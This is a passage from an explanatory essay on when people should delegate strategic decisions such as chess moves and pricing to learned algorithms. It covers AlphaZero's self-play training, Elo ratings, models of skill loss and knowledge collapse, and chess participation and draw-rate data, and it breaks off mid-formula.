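# Delegating Strategic Decisions to Learned Algorithms: Human Skill and the Conditions for Reasonable Delegation

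## How a learned agent comes to outplay people, and what it means to delegate to one

A learned agent is a computer program that chooses actions based on training rather than rules written by a programmer. Such programs now play chess, Go and several other strategy games better than any human, and firms use the same family of methods to bid in auctions, manage stock and set prices. This raises the questions of whether people with access to one will keep learning the skill themselves, and when it is reasonable for them to let the program decide.

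A club chess player may carry an engine, a program that plays and analyses chess, on her phone. It may well be Stockfish, which is free. The Stockfish 18 release note (2026) describes it as stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. After losing a game, she can spend the evening working out where she went wrong, or she can get the answer from the engine in a second. Tournament rules keep the phone out of the playing hall, so she has to find her own moves there, and her skill in doing so depends on how she used the engine at home.

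A firm that sells goods online is in a different position, because it can use the algorithm when it makes a decision. If a program sets prices more profitably than the pricing manager does, the firm can delegate all its pricing to the program. The firm then relies on a program whose aims it had to express as numbers, and in a few years it may have nobody left who could set prices without the program.

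### What makes a decision strategic

The chess move and the price are both strategic decisions because how well they turn out depends on what somebody else chooses. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella is not strategic, since the result depends only on the weather.

Suppose two shops sell similar goods, and a shop that charges $p$ while its rival charges $r$ sells $100 - 2p + r$ units a day. Leaving costs aside, its profit is $p(100 - 2p + r)$, which is highest at $p = (100 + r)/4$. Its best reply to a rival who charges 20 is to charge 30, and its best reply to a rival who charges 40 is to charge 35. The best price therefore depends on the rival's price, and the rival faces the same problem. If each shop makes its best reply to the other, both end up charging about 33 and earning about 2,220 a day, though each would earn 2,500 if both charged 50.

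Chess has no equivalent of that last comparison because it is a zero-sum game. One side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, so the players cannot both gain. Pricing, trade and negotiation are general-sum games, in which the sides can do well or badly together.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a method for finding a good way to act by trying actions and scoring the results numerically. At every step the agent is in a *state*, which is everything in the situation that affects what happens next. In chess, this is the position on the board. For the shop, it is the stock, the date and both shops' recent prices. The agent takes an *action*, such as a move or a price, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, the number the agent is trained to maximise. In chess the reward is 0 until the game ends, then 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. For the shop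 it might be the day's profit.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, often as a probability for each possible action. A *value function* $V(s)$ is an estimate of how well things will turn out from state $s$. The best attainable values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma V(s') \,\right]$$

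Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state, and $\gamma$ a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the immediate reward from the best available action plus the value of the state that action leads to. In a game, the opponent's reply is part of what determines $s'$. Anyone who had the exact value function could play perfectly without looking ahead, by taking the action that leads to the best next state.

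In chess, one could in principle compute the exact value of each position by working backwards from finished games. But Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, puts the number of possible states at around $10^{47}$ for chess and $10^{171}$ for Go, too many for this to be feasible. Reinforcement learning instead estimates the values from experience. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, compares it with the older method, dynamic programming, which requires a model of the environment and goes through every state in every sweep. A reinforcement learner needs only samples of the form "state, action, reward, next state", and updates its estimates only for the states it has just visited.

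That makes enormous problems tractable, but it also makes the method less reliable. Rawat notes that small implementation choices can decide whether an algorithm works at all, and that it can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong. The algorithm also needs a great deal of experience, which usually means a simulator. The rules of chess provide a perfect one, but the shop has nothing comparable and must either model its customers and its rival or experiment on them.

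### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, shows how much an agent can learn from reward alone when the simulator is perfect. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained it separately for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and gave it almost no knowledge of the games beyond their rules.

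Its central component is a neural network, a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, written $\theta$. The network takes in a position $s$ and produces two outputs. The first, $\mathbf{p}$, gives a probability for each possible move and serves as a policy. The second, $v$, forecasts the game's outcome as a number between −1 and 1 and serves as a value function. At the start $\theta$ is random, so neither output is useful.

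The program trains by self-play, playing both sides of each game. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations instead of trying them all. In training, each search consists of 800 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play, favouring moves that the network assigns a high probability, that have led to good values so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages that value into its estimate for every move along the way. After the last simulation, the program counts how often it tried each move in the current position. These counts, as proportions, form a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, from which the program draws its move. A little random noise leads it to sometimes try moves that the network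 assigns a low probability.

The loop works because $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is usually better than $\mathbf{p}$. Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 10%. The search then finds that the move wins a queen and spends 600 of its 800 simulations on it, so $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ gives it 75%. The program has now improved on its first answer without anyone supplying a better one.

When the game is over, the rules supply the outcome $z$: 1, 0 or −1. The program then adjusts $\theta$ so as to reduce

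$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term shrinks as the forecast $v$ approaches the actual result. The second shrinks as the network's initial move probabilities approach those produced by the search, so next time the knight move starts well above 10%. The last term keeps the numbers in $\theta$ small, a common way to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. The adjusted network is then used to play new games. Their searches start from better probabilities and produce better ones, which become the next targets.

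For chess, Silver and colleagues ran this for nine hours and 44 million games, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games. Chess.com's members play 15 to 20 million games a day, according to *Chess Stats*, a page the site last updated in September 2025, so AlphaZero played as many games as they play in two to three days. During training, it independently discovered each of the twelve openings most popular among humans.

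Playing against a copy of itself trains an agent well for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but not necessarily for general-sum games, where the agent may need to persuade a partner to cooperate.

### From Deep Blue to the engine on the phone

Chess programs beat the best humans well before any of them learned in this way. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the classic design to Alan Turing in the early 1950s. It combines a search through possible continuations with an evaluation function that scores the positions where the search stops. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, used this design. Its evaluation function was a weighted sum of 8,150 features of the position, and according to Igami, the team adjusted all the weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters, until the program played well enough. He calls the result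 a calibrated value function. It does the same job as AlphaZero's $v$, but people made it by trial and error.

Hand-tuned shogi programs remained at amateur level. Kunihito Hoki instead fitted the roughly 50 million weights of his program Bonanza statistically to professionals' moves in 50,000 recorded games, and Bonanza won the computer championship in 2006. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, also started from human play. One network learned to predict experts' moves. It then played games against itself, and a second network learned from those games to estimate the chance of winning. DeepMind's next programs, AlphaGo Zero and then AlphaZero, learned without human games.

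In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8 at one minute a move. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The conditions were unfavourable to Stockfish. Silver and colleagues ran it on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for positions it had already analysed. In its FAQ, the Stockfish team recommends increasing that memory with the number of threads, and its rule of thumb gives four gigabytes for 64 threads even when each side has little more than a minute for the whole game. This is only a rough indication, because the advice concerns later versions, and the memory setting is unlikely to account for 28 wins to none. AlphaZero also won 100-game matches starting from each of twelve popular openings. The results are good evidence that AlphaZero was stronger under the match conditions, but they don't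 reliably show by how much.

Stockfish's developers then adopted a learned evaluation and kept their own search. Since version 12, released in September 2020, Stockfish has by default scored positions with a neural network small enough to run on an ordinary processor. According to the version 12 release note, the network learned from the evaluations of millions of positions, and the older evaluation, which experts had crafted from chess concepts, remained available. By version 18, the training data had grown to more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method. Stockfish 19, the newest release, takes the same approach. The engine on the club player's phone therefore combines a search written by programmers with a judgement of positions that comes largely from self-play, by way of Leela.

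### What an Elo rating means

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings mean anything. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has $R_B$, A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, give Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692. The highest official rating that any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The difference is 810 points, $10^{-810/400}$ is about 0.0094, and the engine's expected score is 1/1.0094, or roughly 99%. Over a hundred games the human could hope for about one point, for instance two draws and ninety-eight defeats. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with $e$ in place of 10, which would give only 88%; the usual base is 10.)

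The formula can also convert results into rating differences. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, from August 2020, reports that the new network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264 of 60,000 fast games against the handcrafted evaluation. That score of 63% corresponds to a difference of 93 points. AlphaZero's unbeaten match gives a score of 64%, or only about 100 points, because 72 games were drawn. Strong engines draw so often that a large difference in skill can produce only a small difference in rating.

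The 99% figure deserves some caution, however, because Carlsen earned his rating against people and Stockfish earned its rating against other engines. There are no regular games between the two pools to put their ratings on a common scale. The choice of pool matters even among engines. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in a list for Fischer random chess, a variant with shuffled starting positions, and at 3829 in a list for another set of starting positions. The formula would convert that 264-point gap into an expected score of 82%, even though both ratings belong to the same engine.

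It is still clear that Stockfish would beat a human player. The FAQ calls it almost impossible to rate Stockfish on the human scale, because someone would first have to take at least a handful of draws and wins from it.

### Advice, override and full delegation

In economics, an *agent* acts on behalf of a *principal*, as an estate agent does for a house owner or a manager does for shareholders. Economists study this relationship because the agent often knows more than the principal and may want something different. In reinforcement learning, an agent is whatever chooses the actions, and Rawat lists "agent" among several words that the two fields use differently. A learned agent that sets a firm's prices is an agent in both senses. It has no career to protect, but it was trained on a particular reward, which may not be quite what the firm wants.

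A principal can use an algorithm without delegating to it. When the principal takes *advice*, the algorithm recommends and the principal chooses, as when the club player looks at the engine's preferred line and then decides what to play the next time the position comes up. The principal delegates when the algorithm both chooses and acts. In *delegation with override*, the algorithm's choice takes effect unless the principal replaces it, as when a program changes prices overnight and the manager can reverse any change in the morning. In *full delegation*, the principal cannot replace the algorithm's choice, or has given up the power to do so for a set period.

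A good way to tell which arrangement is in force is to ask what happens when the principal does nothing. If the manager only takes advice, prices stay as they are while she is on holiday, but if she has delegated with an override, the algorithm keeps changing them unsupervised.

The formal arrangement may also differ from the real one. If a manager approves every recommendation unread, the program is in practice setting the prices, even if its formal role is to advise. The power to override is of little use if the program reprices thousands of items an hour and the manager checks once a day. To use any of these powers, she must also be able to recognise a bad price, which is part of the skill she may have stopped practising.

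### How language-model agents differ

Most of what people now call AI agents are language models, which produce text, and they did not learn by self-play. They have access to tools such as a web browser or a firm's own software, and they carry out tasks that a user describes in ordinary words. Their developers first train them to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of human writing, then train them further with reinforcement learning. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and that prediction becomes the reward. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer.

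A language model is closer to the original AlphaGo than to AlphaZero, since it is first trained to imitate people and then trained to maximise reward. But AlphaGo's reward was the result of a game, which is indisputable, whereas a preference between two answers is only evidence of what people want. The person comparing the answers may favour one that is confident but wrong over one that is hesitant but correct.

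A language-model agent also usually lacks rules that give the exact next position for every move, which AlphaZero's search depends on. If it is negotiating a contract by email, it can reason in text about how the other side might respond, but it has no rulebook to check its guess against. It is much easier to direct, however, because a firm can tell it in a sentence what to aim for and change the instruction the next day. AlphaZero takes no instructions, so someone who wanted it to accept a draw would have to change the reward and train it again.

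## The view that people will stop learning what an algorithm does better

Learning to set prices or play chess well takes years of practice, and someone who can get better decisions from an algorithm has less reason to put in those years. People who expect such skills to disappear add that those who practise less get worse, which gives them even more reason to delegate.

### When training pays

A skill can be treated as an investment, which costs something now and pays off later. As an illustration, suppose that a person trains if

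$$c < (1-p)\,g + h$$

Here $c$ is the cost of training, $p$ the share of decisions she delegates, and $g$ what she would gain from deciding well if she made every decision herself. Training improves only the decisions she still makes, so $g$ is weighted by $1-p$. The last term, $h$, is the value of having the skill apart from any improvement in her decisions, for instance because she enjoys using it or colleagues respect her for it.

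Suppose that for a pricing manager $c$ is 30 and $g$ is 100, in thousands of dollars a year. If she delegates nothing, the skill is worth at least 100, so she trains. If a program sets 80% of the prices, the skill is worth 20 plus $h$. She then stops training if $h$ is 0 but continues if $h$ is 15, because 35 is more than 30. She stops once she delegates more than 70% of her decisions if $h$ is 0, or more than 85% if $h$ is 15. If $h$ is above 30, she trains even if she delegates everything.

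The algorithm's strength affects this condition only through $p$, since a firm will delegate more to a better program. But $p$ also depends on whether the manager has trained. If she has, she may see little need to delegate, and making the decisions herself can make her training worthwhile. If she hasn't, she has good reason to delegate, which can leave her too little reason to train. Predicting which outcome she reaches requires tracking her skill and her delegation together over time.

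### Skill and reliance as a feedback loop

Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model this view in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. A learner faces a long series of similar tasks, does some herself and delegates the rest to an algorithm. Her skill $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. (This $\theta$ is unrelated to the $\theta$ of AlphaZero's network.) The algorithm's skill, $\theta_a$, is on the same scale. The expected loss on a task is the squared distance between 1 and the skill of whoever does it, so a learner with a skill of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25 on each task she does herself, and an algorithm with a skill of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.04.

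Her skill changes according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(1-\theta)\left[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta\, p\,\theta\right]$$

The first term in the square brackets represents learning. It grows with the share of tasks she does herself and with her distance from perfection, because she learns from her errors. The second term represents forgetting, which grows with the share she delegates and with the skill she has to lose. $\Delta$ sets how fast she forgets relative to how fast she learns. The factor $\theta(1-\theta)$ in front of the brackets keeps her skill between 0 and 1.

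Her reliance on the algorithm changes according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\, p(1-p)\left[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\right]$$

The square brackets now hold her expected loss minus the algorithm's. She delegates more whenever the algorithm does better than she does, and less whenever it does worse, at a speed set by $\kappa$. She only compares current results and never decides to give up the skill.

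Suppose first that something holds $p$ fixed, such as a company rule about which tasks go to the program. Learning and forgetting then balance at

$$\theta^{\infty} = \frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}$$

With $\Delta = 2$, a learner who always delegates 30% of her tasks ends up with a skill of 0.54, and one who always delegates 80% ends up with 0.11. These losses are large but reversible, because each level of delegation leads to one level of skill, wherever the learner started. If a firm lowered the share of tasks delegated, $p$, the skill would recover.

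That changes when $p$ responds to results. The system then has two stable outcomes. In one of them the learner reaches full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other she delegates everything and her skill falls to zero. (Zero is a convention here. In the general version of the model, skill falls to whatever level a person has without practice.)

Between the two lies a balance point at which the learner is exactly as good as the algorithm and practises just enough to stay so. Her share of delegated tasks there is

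$$p^{\dagger} = \frac{1-\theta_a}{1-\theta_a+\Delta\theta_a}$$

The balance is unstable because if her skill slips slightly below the algorithm's, she delegates a little more, practises a little less and slips further. A slight rise above the algorithm's level leads her to delegate less, practise more and improve further.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single curve through this point divides all possible starting positions. Learners who start with more delegation than the curve allows for their skill lose the skill, and those who start with less become fully skilled. The curve starts from zero delegation at zero skill and never slopes downwards, so a beginner loses the skill at a much lower level of delegation than an expert does, though an expert who delegates enough also loses it.

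### What a better algorithm does to the boundary

With $\Delta = 2$, the balance point is at 33% delegation for an algorithm with a skill of 0.5, 11% for a skill of 0.8, and 5% for a skill of 0.9. Huang and Vishnoi show that the whole curve moves down as the algorithm improves, so a learner who would have kept her skill when using a weak algorithm may lose it when using a strong one.

One can check this by solving the equations numerically for a single learner. Suppose she starts with a skill of 0.5 and delegates a tenth of her tasks, with $\Delta = 2$ and $\kappa = 3$. If the algorithm's skill is 0.6, her delegation rises to about 12% while she improves. She then overtakes the algorithm, stops relying on it and eventually reaches full skill. If the algorithm's skill is 0.8, she also improves at first, from 0.5 to about 0.6, but she is still well behind the algorithm, so she keeps delegating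 more. Once she delegates more than about a quarter of her tasks, forgetting outweighs learning, and her skill declines from then on.

A teacher or employer who looked only at the finished work would find it hard to notice in time that a learner had stopped learning. Huang and Vishnoi compare a learner who has an algorithm with an identical one who doesn't. If the algorithm starts out better than the learner, it can improve her results at first, but after some finite time they fall permanently below those of the unaided learner. This happens no later than when the unaided learner overtakes the algorithm. Starting from a skill of 0.5, the unaided learner needs 4.4 units of the model's time to reach 0.8, about 10 to reach 0.9 and about 103 to reach 0.99. Delegating to a very good algorithm can therefore look like the better choice for a very long time.

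As the algorithm's skill approaches 1, the boundary falls towards zero. In the limit, any learner who delegates at all ends up delegating everything and loses the skill completely. This is the view's most extreme prediction, and it seems to apply directly to games that programs already play far better than people do.

The same limit also means that losing the skill harms results less. A learner who has lost all skill and delegates to an algorithm with a skill of 0.99 loses only 0.0001 per task. The unaided learner would eventually do better than that, but only because in the model practice eventually makes her perfect, and no human chess player has come close to perfect play. If nobody can catch up with the algorithm, delegating everything gives the best results, and the case for keeping the skill has to rest on other reasons, such as valuing it for its own sake or needing someone who can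 take over when the algorithm fails.

### The assumptions, and which of them chess breaks

The model assumes that reliance depends on measured output. This fits the pricing manager fairly well, since she can compare the program's profits with her own. Even if she compares them badly, she may still lose skill. When Huang and Vishnoi added noise to the comparison in simulations, the two outcomes remained, with a sharp transition between them. A learner who overestimates the algorithm behaves as though it were better than it is, so more starting positions lead to low skill.

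The assumption fails in tournament chess because the ban on engines during play keeps $p$ at zero, although players can still use engines for analysis at home. In the equations, the rate of change of $p$ has $p$ as a factor, so a learner who delegates nothing will never start, even when the algorithm is perfect.

A second assumption is that delegated work teaches the learner little. In the basic model it teaches her nothing, and she forgets while the algorithm works. Huang and Vishnoi relax this by letting her learn from the algorithm's output at a rate $\beta$. A learner who delegates everything then keeps a skill of

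$$\theta_{\text{low}} = \frac{\beta\,\theta_a}{\beta+\Delta}$$

If she learns from the output as fast as she forgets, she keeps half the algorithm's skill. To keep 80% of it she would have to learn four times as fast as she forgets. So learning from the output reduces her loss of skill but doesn't eliminate it.

Chess gives some reason to expect a high $\beta$, because an engine shows its preferred line and a player can try other moves against it until she understands why they fail. A pricing program may show the manager only a price. But a chess player can also copy the engine's best move without learning anything, so how far this assumption fails also depends on how people use the engine, which is a question for experiments.

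The third assumption, that skill has no value apart from output, corresponds to setting $h$ to zero in the investment condition. Chess is the clearest counterexample. Someone who plays for pleasure and lets an engine choose her moves will win more games, but she is no longer playing the game herself, which is what she wanted to do. The manager's employer, by contrast, pays for profitable prices and may not care whether the manager could have found them herself.

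Huang and Vishnoi extend their model by adding a fixed penalty $\lambda$ to every delegated task. They interpret it as self-control, a training objective that rewards practice, or friction that an institution imposes. The model doesn't include enjoyment, but $\lambda$ could also represent the satisfaction of deciding for oneself. With this penalty, the learner treats the algorithm as if its loss were $(1-\theta_a)^2 + \lambda$. If $\lambda = 0.24$, an algorithm with a skill of 0.9 has an apparent loss of 0.25, so she relies on it only as much as she would on one with a skill of 0.5. In the basic model's terms, the balance point rises from 5% delegation to 33%.

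Even a small $\lambda$ changes the extreme prediction. With $\lambda = 0.04$, a perfect algorithm is only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.8 would otherwise be. A learner who gets past 0.8 then begins to delegate less, although the algorithm is still better than she is. By contrast, a penalty tied to the quality of the work can stop deterring delegation as the algorithm improves. In another extension, evaluators detect some of the algorithm's output and score it more harshly, with a loss of $1-\theta_a$ instead of $(1-\theta_a)^2$, but both losses shrink to zero as the algorithm approaches perfection.

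The first and third assumptions therefore fail for chess, and perhaps the second does too. If chess players keep their skill, that is strong evidence against a general law that people abandon whatever a machine does better. It is much weaker evidence about pricing, where nothing stops a firm from delegating and the skill is mainly a means to profit.

No one has yet tested the model directly. Huang and Vishnoi chose its equations partly because they are tractable, and present them as a guide to the general pattern. They show how to estimate the parameters, but use invented data in their illustration. They say it would count against the proposed mechanism if a learner's position relative to the estimated boundary did not predict her later independent performance, or if early reliance made no difference after accounting for initial skill.

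Testing this requires measuring people's performance without the algorithm. The tasks a learner chooses to do herself are a biased sample, since she may keep the easy ones. Huang and Vishnoi therefore recommend giving her randomly chosen tasks with no help. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a similar measure, the change in unaided performance between two dates divided by the time between them. A negative value means the person is losing the skill, even if her assisted work is improving. Di Santi and Florida have tried their measures only in a simulation, but the pricing manager's firm could apply this measure by asking her to price a random set of products each quarter with the program switched off.

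### How individual reliance could shrink shared knowledge

The loss discussed so far falls on the person who delegates. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* that it can also fall on everyone else, because people who work something out for themselves often leave behind knowledge that others can use.

Their model distinguishes general knowledge, which is useful to a whole community, from knowledge of one's own situation. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives the example of an investor. She needs to understand shares, bonds and the state of the economy, as well as her own income, her plans and how much risk she can bear. People usually learn both kinds of knowledge together, and as they learn they add a little to what the community knows.

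That addition is what economists call an externality, an effect on other people that the person causing it doesn't take into account. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug to get her system working. Publishing a clear explanation, for instance on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, would help many later programmers but bring her very little. If an AI system fixes the bug for her, she loses her main reason to track it down, and the public explanation is lost too.

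In the model, each generation of learners inherits a stock of general knowledge $X_t$, and the next one inherits

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + E_t} + \Sigma^2$$

where $E_t$ is what this generation's effort adds. The term $\Sigma^2$ represents change in the world, such as new diseases or financial instruments, which makes part of the old knowledge out of date. Without fresh effort the stock shrinks.

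How much effort people put into learning depends on their general knowledge and on how accurate AI's personal advice is. An investor gets more out of studying her own finances if she understands what a bond is, but she doesn't need to work out the answer if AI gives her accurate advice. Better AI therefore reduces effort and, with it, the stock of general knowledge, so the next generation gains less from making an effort.

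Whether this spiral can end in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage change in effort for each 1% change in its return. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% fall in the return would cut effort by about a third. When the stock $X$ is very small, keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to $X^2$. The return on effort is proportional to $\sqrt{X}$, so people choose effort proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity. If $\varepsilon$ is above 4, that exponent is greater than 2, and as $X$ shrinks, the effort people make falls faster than the effort required.

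Acemoglu and colleagues find that below 4, general knowledge settles at a positive level, which is lower when the AI is more accurate. Above 4, their model has the same structure as Huang and Vishnoi's. A community keeps a high stock of knowledge if it starts with enough, and loses it all otherwise. More accurate AI raises the amount needed at the start, and beyond a certain accuracy, the community loses all its knowledge no matter how much it starts with.

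Everyone in this model uses AI sensibly and benefits from its advice at the time. The harm comes from contributions to general knowledge that people don't make because they have no reason to. Under a mild technical condition, long-run welfare peaks at an intermediate level of AI accuracy and then falls. At the extreme, welfare drops to zero, because the model assumes that knowledge of one's own situation, including any the AI supplies, is worthless without general knowledge. This conclusion would be considerably weaker if the AI also supplied enough general knowledge.

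Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could deliberately make the advice less precise, if necessary after withholding it completely for a time so that the stock of human knowledge can recover. They also find that pooling human knowledge more effectively always raises welfare. This policy is much easier to recommend because it doesn't require making a useful tool worse. Kallel's (2026) critical appraisal of the model, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, favours the same remedy.

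The evidence so far concerns the first step of the argument. Kallel cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow. Acemoglu and colleagues point to research that links the site's decline to people taking their questions to AI, and to a similar pattern on Wikipedia for topics that ChatGPT covers well. This supports the claim that people contribute less when they can get answers privately. It doesn't show that programmers as a group know less, and it provides little evidence on whether effort is elastic enough for a collapse. The working paper is purely theoretical and hasn't been peer reviewed, so it doesn't settle that question either.

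Games are again a partial exception. The basic model assumes that only people produce general knowledge, but Acemoglu and colleagues, citing AlphaGo Zero, note that self-play can produce new knowledge where rules provide a reliable test of success. They represent this as a constant amount added to the stock of general knowledge in every period. Any positive amount keeps the stock from falling to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces human effort and the total stock. A chess engine can keep finding new opening ideas even if every grandmaster retires, but a pricing program has no comparable test for its explanation of why customers left.

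People who enjoy learning could have a similar effect. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model assumes separate generations of identical people who all choose the same effort, and argues that overlapping generations and differences in preferences would change its results on stability. The equation for $X$ gives this objection some support. If a minority studied a subject whatever the return, they would add a constant amount to the stock, as self-play does, and it could not collapse completely. Compulsory training would work in much the same way, and Acemoglu and colleagues mention the minimum years of study that medicine requires. Chess plainly has such a minority, but it is harder to imagine people studying the pricing of household goods for pleasure after a program had taken over the work.

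## The view that people will keep the skill, and the record of chess and Go

People who expect a skill like chess to survive argue that players learn it mainly because they enjoy the game and want to beat particular opponents and be known as strong players, rather than to find the best move. These reasons remain even when a program plays better, as long as players compare themselves with other people.

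In terms of the investment condition, $h$ is large for these players, and the ban on engines during play keeps $p$ at zero. A tournament also still rewards good decisions, because the prizes go to whoever plays better than the other entrants, however strong the engines are. In 2020, four years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the leading Go professional Shin Jin-seo won 920,754 dollars in prize money, according to Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*

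Programs beat the best humans at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, long enough ago to see whether people kept the skill. If the argument is right, people should still play both games, at least as well as before.

### How many people still play chess

The playing site Chess.com announced in *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) that its membership had grown from 100 million in December 2022 to 250 million by early 2026. It was therefore gaining about 47 million members a year nearly thirty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

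Membership overstates how many people play, because it is a running total of registrations. Somebody who signed up in 2020 and stopped after two games can still count, and one person may have several accounts. The announcement gives no figure for active players, but Chess.com's members play 15 to 20 million games a day, with at most two members in each, so no more than 40 million members, or 16%, can be playing on a given day. The real number is probably much lower, since people who play online often play several games in a row.

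Tournament players are a far smaller group, but they have clearly put work into the skill. In June 2026, chessstats.app's *Top Standard Chess Players* (2026) listed 297,286 active players with an international rating for slow games, about one for every 840 members of Chess.com. A single count doesn't show whether the number has grown since engines became unbeatable. However, 41% of the 239,259 players in the site's age table are under 20, so they took up chess when programs already outplayed everyone. Even if none of the 58,000 players missing from the table were that young, the share would still be a third.

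It is harder to say whether engines contributed to the growth. Angelopoulos and Wielemaker (2026), in *Chess_db*, which describes software for handling large collections of games, suggest that easy access to something close to the objective truth about a position spurs players on, contrary to the unspoken assumption that unbeatable engines would extinguish interest in chess. They offer no data to support this. They also mention that people often attribute the recent boom to the pandemic lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*.

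The timing favours the lockdowns as the explanation for the boom in chess. Lichess, a free playing site, publishes a file of all its games each month, and Angelopoulos and Wielemaker note a marked increase in the files' size in April 2020. *The Queen's Gambit* didn't appear until that October, so it can only have added to a boom already under way. Live chess streams also drew large audiences around then, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the lockdowns, which kept viewers at home. Chess.com's announcement also cites later events, such as a surge in Indian participation in 2024, when Gukesh Dommaraju became the youngest world champion.

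The Lichess files have stayed at about 30 gigabytes a month for the past five years, while Chess.com's membership more than doubled in just over three years. File size measures play only roughly, and some players may have switched sites, but the contrast is another reason not to treat registrations as a measure of activity. By 2020 engines had been better than people for two decades, so their strength can't explain the timing of the boom. The figures are good evidence that engines haven't driven large numbers of people away from chess, though they do little to show that engines attract people to it.

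### Lee Sedol's reasons for retiring

Go players could have quit after AlphaGo, and the most famous recent player, Lee Sedol, did. He retired in 2019, after 25 years as a professional and three years after AlphaGo defeated him. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that, even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (quoted in CNN, 2019).

He said more about this in interviews in 2024. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports that he retired because he could no longer enjoy playing, and that he thought people had lost their awe for creativity and originality since AI appeared. He had seen Go as an art form and an extension of his personality, according to The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI*. Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reports that he also compared learning Go from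 AI to looking at the answer sheet.

Lee's account is a problem for the argument because it concerns the motives that a stronger machine was supposed not to affect. He had wanted to be the best at Go, and being the best human was not enough for him. He had also enjoyed creating something original, and he enjoyed it less once a program could produce better moves. In the investment condition, his $h$ fell when the algorithm improved.

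This may affect champions more than other players. A player who already knows that thousands of people are better than she is loses little when a program is better too. Lee is also only one person, looking back on a painful defeat. Neither his retirement nor the growth of chess shows whether amateurs have given up Go since 2016.

### What draws reveal about chess players' strength

Even if as many people play as before, they could all be playing worse. Average ratings would not show this, because ratings compare players with one another and need not fall if everyone gets worse by the same amount.

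*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) avoids this problem by counting draws. Strong players draw with each other more often than weak players do. Before the pandemic, players rated 1700 drew 27% of their games against each other, while players rated 2300 drew 40%. If players with a given rating start to draw more often, they may have become stronger.

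Ben-Moshe and Genesove study 3.9 million slow tournament games, played face to face between March 2015 and November 2023 by people rated at least 1500. They compare the five years before the pandemic with the period from September 2021, when regular tournaments had resumed. Draws rose from 23.6% of games to 27.7%. The rate had been almost flat before the pandemic, and it showed no sign of falling back by the end of 2023.

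A change in who was playing explains little of the rise in draws. The median rating fell slightly, from 1951 to 1928 points, which on its own should have meant fewer draws. Ben-Moshe and Genesove also looked at pairs of players who met in both periods with the same player playing white. Adjusted for ratings, the draw rate in these pairings rose by four percentage points, about the same as in the full sample.

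To express the change in rating points, they looked for the earlier rating whose results best matched those of each later rating $R$. The formula that fits best is

$$f(R) = 559.9 + 0.792R$$

A player rated 2000 after the pandemic performed like a player rated 2144 before it. Before the pandemic, a player rated 2000 was rated higher than 75% of the players in the data, and one rated 2144 was rated higher than 88%. The difference is larger at lower ratings (1700 corresponds to a pre-pandemic 1906) and smaller near the top (2300 corresponds to 2382).

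Ratings hid this because of the way the system updates them. After each game, a player's new rating is

$$R' = R + K(S - E)$$

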